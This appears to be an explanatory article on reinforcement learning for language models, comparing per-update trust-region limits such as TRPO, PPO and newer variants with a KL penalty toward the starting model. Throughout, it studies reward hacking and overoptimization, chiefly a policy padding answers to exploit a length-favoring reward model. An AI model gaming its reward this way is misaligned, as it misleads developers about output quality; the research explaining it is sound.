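# Limits on each update versus limits on total drift from the starting model in reinforcement learning

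## Three policies and a reward checked only near the first

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer gives the output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models that only continue text into assistants that follow instructions, and to train them on mathematics and code. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response.

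Developers restrict how far training moves the policy in two ways. A per-update limit keeps the policy close to what it was just before each update. A reference penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the model that training began with. Both can measure distance with the KL divergence, so they are easy to confuse, but the difference matters when the reward is reliable only for outputs like the starting model's.

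### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop for language models. The policy receives a prompt from a dataset and samples a response. A reward model, a second neural network that predicts human ratings, scores the response. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights slightly based on the score, and the loop repeats with the next batch of prompts. A run often goes through thousands or millions of batches.

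The optimizer uses the advantage, which is how much better a response or token did than the policy's average. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the reward the policy can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is its average expected reward from s. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, though many implementations treat a whole response as one action. If the policy averages 0.6 on a prompt, a response that scores 0.9 has an advantage of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.2 has an advantage of −0.4 and becomes less likely. So a feature that earns even slightly more than average from the scorer tends to be reinforced in batch after batch.

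Three versions of the policy figure in this loop. The initial policy, π_0, is the model as it stood before the first update, usually after some supervised training on example answers. The old policy, π_old, is the version that generated the current batch of responses. The current policy, π, is the version that the optimizer is changing now. (π_old needs its own name because the optimizer often takes several steps on one batch, and after the first of them the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses.)

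π, π_old and π_0 are the same model at the first batch. After that, π_old is updated with each batch and stays close to π, while π_0 stays fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarizers on 2 million sampled responses in batches of 512, so π_old was updated about 3,900 times in a run.

### What the reward model has seen

The true reward is what the designers want, such as correct and useful answers. Nobody can compute it for millions of responses, so training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that is supposed to track it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts reward models, AI judges, and programs such as unit tests and answer checkers as proxies, all of which capture only part of what the designers care about.

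A reward model learns from a particular set of outputs. In Ziegler and colleagues' procedure, the initial policy π_0 writes several responses to each prompt, people pick the best one, and the reward model learns to give that response the highest score. If the developers collect no further data, the reward model learns only from comparisons between outputs of π_0.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and we will use it throughout. Suppose that π_0 writes answers of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that nearly all the answers people compared had 50 to 150 tokens. Within that range, longer answers usually contained more useful information, so people usually preferred them, and the reward model learned that longer is better. That is roughly right at 120 tokens but wrong at 400, where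 the extra text is mostly padding, and the training data had no 400-token answers to correct it. Longer answers keep getting positive advantages, so the policy gradually writes more.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed something close to the first half of this story in *A Long Way to Go*. On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions, their reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, even with a mild reference penalty. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, about 2% of the gain in reward remained. It is less clear whether the longer answers were worse. Simulated judges preferred them to the initial model's answers 58% of the time, though Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favor length. The evidence for the second half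 of the story is a remark by Gao and colleagues that they saw optimized policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

Reward models have changed since then, and not all of them still favor longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on school mathematics questions, using concise and wordy versions of correct answers. All five showed some bias related to length, but its direction has become harder to guess. An older model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to remove that preference, scored wordy correct answers lower, sometimes below wrong answers. The argument here requires only that a feature can track quality in the training data and stop tracking it elsewhere.

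*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more data may not fix this if all of it comes from π_0. Suppose one reward model is the best fit to unlimited comparisons of π_0's outputs, and a second is the best fit to comparisons of the current policy's outputs. On the current policy's outputs, the first model can never do better than the second, and it generally does worse once the policy has moved away from π_0. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. Any fitted model must therefore make errors somewhere, and the one fitted to π_0's outputs makes them on outputs that π_0 rarely produces.

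A toy problem illustrates the point. Each action is a point on a plane, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane. The initial policy is a cloud of points around the center, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points well while the policy stayed near the center. As the policy moved away, the rankings quickly got worse, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

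A reward model can still give useful scores to outputs unlike those it was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested theirs on an outside collection of chatbot replies, probably quite unlike its training data, and it still gave clearly lower scores to the harmful ones. They also trained small policies against reward models whose data came mostly from a much larger model. The small policies' outputs were unfamiliar to the reward models from the start, but the policies improved, although some runs were unstable. Distance from π_0 is thus a stand-in for distance from the outputs on which somebody checked the reward, which is harder to measure. The two distances are close when π_0 produced those outputs, as is usually the case.

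### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behavior the designers did not want. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines it precisely enough that hacks can be counted. A response is a hack if its proxy reward is above one threshold and its true reward is below another. A padded 400-token answer with a top score from the reward model that favors length would count as a hack. In the paper's coding tasks, the proxy is a test program used in training, and a better set of tests, never used in training, stands in for the true reward.

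Overoptimization is the stage of a training run when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Measuring it requires a second scorer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose, peaked and then fell. Bai and colleagues saw a related divergence without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early on, but later the scores from the model not used to train the policy were lower.

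Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls, rather than levelling off, mainly for the reason seen in the length example: the policy's outputs leave the range of the reward model's training data, and outside that range the link between proxy and true reward weakens. If the proxy were just the true reward plus independent random noise, part of the optimization would go into selecting outputs whose noise happened to be high, and the policy would improve less than its score suggested. But they prove that it would still improve under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, so noise of this kind doesn't explain the decline.

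### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words, draw outcomes from P and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

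Suppose we sort answers into just two kinds, short and long. The initial policy writes a long answer 20% of the time, and the current policy does so 50% of the time. Then

KL(π, π_0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats.

Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

KL(π_0, π) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193 nats.

Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. There are far too many possible responses to sum over in practice, so Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, estimates it by sampling responses from the policy, computing the log-probability of every token under both models, and summing the differences.

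For small changes, the square root of the KL divergence behaves like a distance. If the share of long answers goes from 20% to 21%, the KL divergence from the initial policy is about 0.00031 nats. At 22% it is about 0.00122, so doubling the change about quadruples the divergence and doubles its square root, from about 0.018 to 0.035. As Bai and colleagues also explain, this is because KL divergence has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions coincide. The slope there is zero, so the leading term for a small change is proportional to the square of that change. Gao and colleagues therefore plot their results against d = √KL(π, π_0). The approximation gets worse for large changes, but for small ones, a tiny KL divergence can accompany a noticeable change in behavior, since 0.01 nats corresponds to 0.1 on the square-root scale.

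### Two limits

The per-update limit in its plainest form comes from TRPO, the method in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. For every update it requires

KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ,

where π_new is the policy after the update, δ is a small number that the developers choose, and the KL divergence is an average over the situations that the old policy encountered. PPO, the later and more widely used method, pursues the same aim by clipping, without a hard constraint on KL divergence.

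The reference penalty leaves the size of single updates alone and changes what the policy is trying to maximize:

reward − β · KL(π, π_0).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the starting model. At β = 0.1, going from 20% to 50% long answers in the two-outcome example would add a penalty of 0.022, so the policy gains from the move only if the average learned reward rises by more than that. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including keeping the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same objective and gives a similar reason, that a policy which maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit its errors.

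A training run can have both limits at once, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs did by using PPO with the penalty in the reward. Only the penalty contains π_0. Once the policy in the running example writes 300-token answers, π_old does too, and the per-update limit measures the next step from there. The per-update limit still has some effect on total drift, because a policy that takes small steps moves away from π_0 more slowly, as Gao and colleagues point out about PPO. But the reward model in the example goes wrong at 400 tokens however slowly the policy gets there.

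## What TRPO and PPO limit in a single update

Per-update limits exist because the data for each update comes from a policy slightly different from the one being updated. The scores in a batch are for responses the old policy wrote, which the current policy might no longer write. The scores are a good guide only while the changes to the policy are small.

### Estimating a gain from old samples

Training algorithms reuse old samples by reweighting them. The weight is the probability ratio,

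ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

where both probabilities are for the same token after the same preceding text. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.10 and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.12, then ρ = 1.2 and the sample counts as 1.2 samples. The average of ρ · A over the batch, where A is the advantage, estimates what the update would gain. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call an objective built this way a surrogate, because it stands in for the reward that the new policy would actually collect.

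The weights correct for how often the new policy picks a token, but not for how often it reaches the text before that token. Suppose a policy can insert an example at each of two points in an answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer contains exactly one example and 0 otherwise. The old policy inserts an example with probability 0.2 at each point, so its average reward is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In its samples, adding an example usually raises the reward from 0 to 1, because the other point is usually empty.

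Suppose an update raises both probabilities to 0.3. The surrogate predicts an average reward of 0.44, and the actual average is 0.42. If the update instead raises them to 0.8, the surrogate predicts 1.04, which is more than the highest possible reward. The actual average is 0.32, the same as before the update, because most answers now contain two examples. The error is 0.02 for a change of 0.1 and 0.72 for a change of 0.6, so it grows with the square of the change.

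The surrogate and the actual average reward have the same value and slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the actual reward. Schulman and colleagues point out that this doesn't determine how big a step to take.

### The TRPO bound

Kakade and Langford had answered that question in 2002 for a special kind of update, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. They proved that the surrogate overstates the result by at most a constant times α². Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies by replacing α with a measure of the distance between them. Their bound is

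J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max KL(π_old, π_new), with C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)².

J is the return, the total reward that a policy collects on average, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. L is the surrogate, here the old policy's return plus the estimated gain. The KL term is the largest divergence between the two policies in any situation, so a large difference in just one situation makes it large. In the constant C, A_max is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which a choice still matters.

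The penalty grows with the square of the distance because the surrogate is wrong only when the new policy departs from the old one twice. The new policy must first act differently, which takes it to situations the old policy would have reached less often, and then act differently again there. The probability of each departure is proportional to the distance. A standard inequality then replaces the squared distance with the KL divergence.

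If the policy doesn't change, the KL term is zero and L equals the old return, so the two sides of the bound are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the return by at least as much. If an algorithm maximizes the right-hand side at every update, the return never falls.

That algorithm would be very slow. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats subtracts about 4 from the guaranteed return. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with the constraint KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ, which uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a weaker guarantee for this kind of step. An update can lower the return, but by no more than an amount that depends on δ.

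For language models, C is usually infinite because developers don't usually discount rewards within a response (γ = 1). *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for responses of at most T tokens. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, or the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If D is the largest such distance between the two policies' next-token distributions and rewards are at most 1 in size, the penalty is 2T(T − 1) · D². For 1,000 tokens, the coefficient is about 2 million, so the penalty exceeds 1 when D exceeds about 0.0007. The paper also gives a bound based on the average distance, which is tighter for long responses, but its penalty still reaches 1 when the distances along a response add up to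 0.25.

Developers use far larger thresholds than that. One method described below allows a distance of 0.15 at a single token. So the theory gives a good reason to keep updates small, but its guarantee doesn't cover the updates developers actually make.

Later work has mostly changed the distance measure used in the bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a family of divergences. Both papers still measure distance from the policy that produced the samples.

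### Improvement under which reward?

Schulman and colleagues call J the true objective to distinguish it from the surrogate L. J is the average of whatever reward function the developers supply, and the advantages in L are computed from the same function. If that function is a reward model, the bound applies to the reward model's score.

Suppose the policy trained against the length-favoring reward model now writes 380-token answers, and an update would take it to 385. The step is small, and the old policy's samples include answers on both sides of that length. All the conditions for a reliable update can hold, and the average score can rise as guaranteed, even though the extra five tokens are padding. The proof would hold equally for a reward function that measured only length.

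The bound addresses only the error from using old samples to predict a new policy's score. An error in the score itself appears on both sides of the inequality, and no choice of δ removes it.

### PPO's clipped objective, case by case

TRPO's constraint requires second-order optimization, which is expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method that needs only ordinary gradient steps. For every sampled token, PPO maximizes

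min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The table uses the advantages from the earlier example, +0.3 for a good response and −0.4 for a bad one.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρ · A | Clipped ratio · A | Minimum | This token's push on its own probability |
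|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | up |
| +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | up |
| +0.3 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | none |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | none |
| −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 | down |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | down |

When a token with a positive advantage of 0.3 has a ratio of 1.3, the minimum in PPO's objective is 0.36. It stays at 0.36 however much further the ratio rises, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens when a token with a negative advantage has a ratio below 0.8. In both cases, the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favors.

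A ratio can also leave the range in the wrong direction, as when the ratio for a token with a positive advantage drops to 0.7. This can happen because all tokens share the same network weights, so a step that changes one token's probability changes others too. In this case the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient pushes the probability back up. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum and clipped the ratio directly, and training failed on all their simulated-robot tasks.

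At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping can have an effect only if developers reuse the batch for further steps. Cai and colleagues took eight steps on each batch of 1,024 responses. For the next batch, developers set π_old to the current policy, which returns every ratio to 1. A token whose probability rose from 10% to 12% in one batch can therefore rise to 14.4% in the next without any clipping. The center of the allowed range moves with the policy, and the next section covers how far it can move over a whole run.

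The PPO paper also contains a KL penalty, which subtracts β · KL(π_old, π_new) from the objective, so it too measures from the latest old policy. It is easy to mistake for the reference penalty because both have the same form and use the symbol β. Schulman and colleagues adjusted β automatically, doubling it when an update's divergence was more than 1.5 times a target value and halving it when the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5.

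"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares clipping, KL penalties, and no limit at all on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random. Some limit on the update is therefore needed when training starts from a random network.

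### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping removes a token's incentive to move further, but it doesn't stop the token from moving. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) draws the same line between the two methods: TRPO's constraint defines a region that the new policy must stay in, and PPO's clipped objective formally defines no such region. (The paper adds that clipping has theoretical support of another kind, since a framework called mirror learning also gives guarantees of steady improvement for it.)

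Wang and colleagues explained how a ratio can move further outside the clipping range even after clipping removes its gradient. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.25, so it contributes no gradient. A similar token elsewhere in the batch has a ratio of 1.1 and still contributes one. The step that raises the second token's probability changes the shared weights. If the gradients of the two tokens' probabilities point in similar directions, that step also raises the first token's ratio, say to 1.3. Optimizers with momentum, which carry over part of the previous steps, can have the same effect. In a million samples from their benchmark tasks, the combined gradient pointed in a direction that would push the ratio further out for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

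Wang and colleagues then measured the ratios at the end of each update, with ε = 0.2. On three of the robot tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping range. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, although the intended maximum was 1.2. Clipping still restrained the policy. When they widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew much further and training failed on all the tasks.

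Even keeping the ratio in range doesn't limit the KL divergence, because PPO computes the ratio only for the token that the old policy sampled. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the old policy sampled the first. The update keeps the first at 0.5 but moves almost all of the third token's probability to the second, so the third falls to one in a million. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but KL(π_old, π_new) is about 2.3 nats. As the third probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove this for any choice among three or more actions.

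Truly PPO modifies PPO by adding a penalty when the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, so the objective pushes the policy back instead of going flat. On a simulated walking robot, it reached a set score in a little over half as many steps as PPO. Like PPO, it compares the new policy with π_old.

The 20% per-token range also allows much larger changes in the probability of a long response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, none of them triggers clipping, but the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of 1.2^100, or about 80 million. For example, if the old policy gave each token a probability of 0.8, it would write that exact response about twice in 10 billion attempts. The new policy would give each token a probability of 0.96 and write the response about once in 60 attempts.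 This is an extreme case, since tokens in a batch rarely all move together.

### How often clipping acts in language models

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on robot control and video games. A pretrained language model, by contrast, already assigns most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step when reinforcement learning begins.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of PPO's clipping on models of about 7 billion parameters, which they trained with a learned reward model to summarize posts and to act as assistants. For every combination of dataset and model, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. Turning it off didn't reduce the reward and, if anything, increased it slightly. They concluded that large updates were rare because the policy changed so slowly from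 one batch to the next.

These runs also had a reference penalty, and Ahmadian and colleagues say that they didn't study overoptimization. Their result therefore concerns training stability and gives no reason to think that total distance from π_0 is harmless. It also suggests that the per-update limit did little to limit that distance in training of this kind. Since clipping rarely took effect, the penalty and the length of the run would have mattered more.

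Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve every problem at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on the update improved at first and then collapsed, even with a very low learning rate. This was partly because language-model developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical, and without a limit, this mismatch grew during training.

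Qi and colleagues found that at most 0.5% of updates lowered a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 in response to a negative advantage. Blocking only those updates kept training stable, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. So a low clipping rate doesn't by itself show that a limit is unnecessary. Ahmadian and colleagues removed the limit, but their models wrote short summaries and chat replies, and the reference penalty also restrained the policy.

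### Direct measures of divergence

Qi and colleagues trace PPO's trouble with language models to its reliance on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. If a rare token goes from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has risen by only about 0.001. If a common token goes from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the range, although its probability has fallen by 0.19. PPO therefore blocks harmless changes to rare tokens and allows large changes to common ones. The blocked changes can be useful, since a small model learned noticeably faster when Qi and colleagues stopped clipping tokens with a probability below 0.1.

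The paper's method, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), blocks a token's contribution only if it would move the ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the old and new distributions is above a threshold. PPO shares the first condition but applies its threshold to the ratio instead of the divergence. Computing the full divergence over a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is 0.00099 in the first example and 0.19 in the second. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

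DPPO's stability also depended on which policy it measured from. Some training programs recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measure from those. Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues did this, but stayed stable when they measured from the probabilities that the generating program had used. Using the generating program's probabilities makes the anchor more exact and ties the limit even more closely to the latest batch.

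Cai and colleagues describe PPO, DPPO and several related methods as combinations of two choices, which divergence to use and how to estimate it from samples. The total variation distance equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO in effect limits |ρ − 1| for a single draw, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. Their best combination used a KL-based measure and weighted each token's contribution by its old probability, so that rare tokens had more room to change.

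Cai and colleagues tested the combinations on an 8-billion-parameter model, without the reference penalty in any run. The baseline was GRPO, a variant of PPO that computes a response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The best combination averaged 41.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 27.7% for GRPO's standard clipping, and 59.7% on programming problems, compared with 52.4%.

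### Projection

Clipping and DPPO both discard a token's gradient once the token is over the limit. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) corrects the distribution instead. For each token, it checks the KL divergence between the new next-token distribution and the old one. If the divergence is above the limit, it replaces the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies the limit, which is a kind of weighted average of the new and the old. The training objective uses this projected distribution, and gradients pass through the projection, so tokens at the limit still contribute to learning.

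The method is computationally practical because five to ten tokens usually hold 99.999% of a language model's probability, and the projection can work with those. With GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, TROLL raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 64.0% to 69.1%. With another algorithm, GSPO, the model trained with clipping got no answers right, while TROLL reached 70.6%.

The projection comes closer to a real bound than clipping does, but it applies only to the distribution inside the training objective, so the network's own output can still exceed the limit. Becker and colleagues add a term that pulls this output back toward the projected distribution, and the next batch is sampled from the output itself. They state that TROLL constrains updates relative to the policy from the previous step, not to a fixed reference.

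### A budget along the response

The methods so far apply the same limit to every token separately, which doesn't solve the multiplication problem. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPPO (Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization) to address it. CPPO is based on the observation that a change at an early token alters the context for every token after it, so its contribution to the error in the surrogate grows with the number of tokens still to come.

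CPPO addresses this with two limits on the distance from the old policy. The first is stricter for early tokens than for late ones. In the smaller models tested, it rises from 0.15 at the start of a response to about 0.19 at the end. The second is meant to keep the average distance over the tokens so far near a set value, which for one model is 0.015, a tenth of the 0.15 limit for a single token. Suppose the distance is 0.03 at each of the first ten tokens. Ignoring the position weights, the total is 0.30, so the limit for the eleventh token is 0.15 + 10 × 0.015 − 0.30 = 0. CPPO then blocks any contribution that would move the eleventh token further from the old policy, whereas DPPO would still allow a distance of 0.15.

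Mao and colleagues compared the methods on three years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the best average scores during training were 38.2% for GRPO with clipping, 49.2% for DPPO and 54.8% for CPPO. DPPO and CPPO used the same divergence measure and basic threshold, so the difference between their scores comes from how CPPO distributes the allowed divergence along the response. Performance dropped when the researchers shuffled the position-dependent thresholds among the tokens, which supports their argument about early tokens.

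The budget is tighter than a per-token limit but still allows large changes to whole responses. If two policies differ by 0.015 at each of 100 tokens, they can give different answers up to 78% of the time. The "cumulative" in CPPO's name refers to a sum over the tokens of one response, which restarts at zero for each response. After each batch, CPPO also replaces the old policy from which it measures distances, so it keeps no record of how far earlier batches moved the policy.

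### Better limits and a learned reward

Most of these experiments used problems whose answers a program can check, so a higher reward usually meant more correct answers. Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, on two chat models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. In both cases the reward rose faster and ended higher than with GRPO.

A better per-update limit should make training more efficient in this way, whatever the reward measures. In this case, an AI judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 preferred the smaller model's answers to a comparison model's about 80% of the time, with or without a correction for length. But with the reward model from the running example, the same efficiency would take the policy to 400-token answers in fewer batches.

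## How small updates add up to a large distance

With a limit of 0.01 nats per update, 100 updates can move the policy about 100 nats from the starting model. Adding the limits gives only 1 nat, but KL divergences don't add like ordinary distances. The total is closer to 100 nats if successive updates push the policy in the same direction, as they do when the reward has a consistent flaw, and closer to 1 nat if they don't.

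### Aligned and unrelated updates

If distance is measured as the square root of the divergence, an update of δ nats covers a distance of √δ. If N such updates all point in the same direction, their distances add up to N√δ, and squaring gives a total divergence of about N²δ. For example, an update of 0.01 nats covers a distance of 0.1, so a hundred of them cover a distance of 10, which corresponds to about 100 nats.

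If the direction of each update is independent of the others, later updates partly undo earlier ones. The policy follows a random walk, in which the squared distances add on average, so the total divergence is about Nδ, or 1 nat after 100 updates.

Suppose the initial policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, and that updates only shift the mean. The quadratic rule is then exact, and a shift of m tokens gives a divergence of m²/(2 · 20²) nats. An update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by about 2.8 tokens. If 100 such updates all lengthen the answers, the mean reaches about 383 tokens, a length at which the reward model in the running example rewards padding. If each update is equally likely to lengthen or shorten the answers, the mean typically ends up about 28 tokens from where it started, well inside the range of lengths that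 people compared.

Errors in the advantages come from two sources. The first is the random sampling of prompts and responses, which differs from batch to batch, so its effects on the policy mostly cancel. The second is the reward model, which is the same function in every batch. If it overrates length, long responses get advantages that are too high in every batch. This continues even as the policy's responses get longer, because the advantage compares each response with the policy's current average. When the average response has 300 tokens, a response with 310 still gets too high an advantage.

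The constant part of an update doesn't have to be large to account for most of the drift eventually. Suppose that 0.0001 of the 0.01 nats comes from movement in a fixed direction and the other 0.0099 from random movement. After 100 updates, each part has contributed about 1 nat. After 1,000, the fixed direction has contributed 100 nats and the random movement about 10.

Real training runs look more like the aligned case. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. In their main run, the R² of these fits (the share of the variation that the line explains) clustered near 0.8. Fits to the log-probabilities that the model gave to tokens in a fixed set of texts had similar R² values. The log-probabilities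 of "wait" and "but", for example, rose steadily. Typical R² values stayed above 0.7 in all 13 settings they tried, which covered several algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

A straight line fitted to a random walk with no trend gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, so an R² of 0.7 is weaker evidence of a straight path than it may seem. It is still clearly higher than the values of around 0.4 from supervised training of the same model. Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward signal, which cancels over many steps and leaves a steady drift toward whatever patterns earn reward most often.

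Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained models on mathematics problems for 500 steps. When they kept only the change along a single direction in each weight matrix, the model retained nearly all of its gain in accuracy. Movement along that direction grew almost linearly during training, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Extrapolating this trend from the first 75 steps gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 71.5% after all 500 steps.

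In both studies a program checked the answers, so the updates accumulated in a mostly useful direction. They would presumably also accumulate toward a flaw if it earned reward just as regularly. In PPO runs with learned reward models and no reference penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly quadratically.

The N²δ rule gives only a rough size, because the quadratic approximation fails for large changes. A single update can already change the probability of a whole response too much for the approximation to hold. *EPIC* (2026) tracked the product of the probability ratios from the start of a response up to each token. The mean absolute logarithm of this product had a median of 0.70 over the training steps and a maximum of 1.26, which correspond to factors of about 2 and 3.5. For changes this large, the quadratic formula understates the divergence for text that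 has become more likely and overstates it for text that has become less likely.

### Ratios that multiply

In PPO, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one resets to 1 with each new batch. With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, the probability of a rewarded token can therefore grow by 20% per update, or by a factor of 1.2^N over N updates.

Suppose a token that begins some unwanted behavior has an initial probability of 0.1%. At the maximum rate of increase, its probability reaches about 0.9% after 12 updates, 3.8% after 20, and 49% after 34, and it approaches certainty at the 38th. Ziegler and colleagues' runs had about 3,900 batches, so 38 updates is about 1% of such a run.

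A KL limit restrains the early part of this growth even less. Raising the token's probability from 0.1% to 0.12% produces a KL divergence of less than 0.00002 nats. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the probability could rise from 0.1% to about 1.35% in a single update and approach 100% in a little over 20 updates.

These are the fastest rates at which the token's probability could grow if every update stayed within the limit. At first, a token with a probability of 0.001 rarely appears in the samples, and the reward can reinforce it only when it does. In a batch of 512 responses with one opportunity each, the chance that it appears at least once is about 40%. This obstacle disappears as the token's probability rises and it appears more often.

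### An exact formula for the total

Replacing the hard limit with a penalty makes it possible to calculate the accumulation exactly. Suppose each update finds the policy that maximizes

reward − β · KL(π, π_old).

As with the KL penalty in the PPO paper, the distance is from the old policy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't change the objective. The quantity r(y) − β · ln[π_new(y)/π_old(y)] must therefore be the same for every response y, where r(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives

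π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1". Each response's probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward.

If the reward function stays the same, the next update multiplies by the same factor again. After N updates,

π_N(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(N · r(y)/β).

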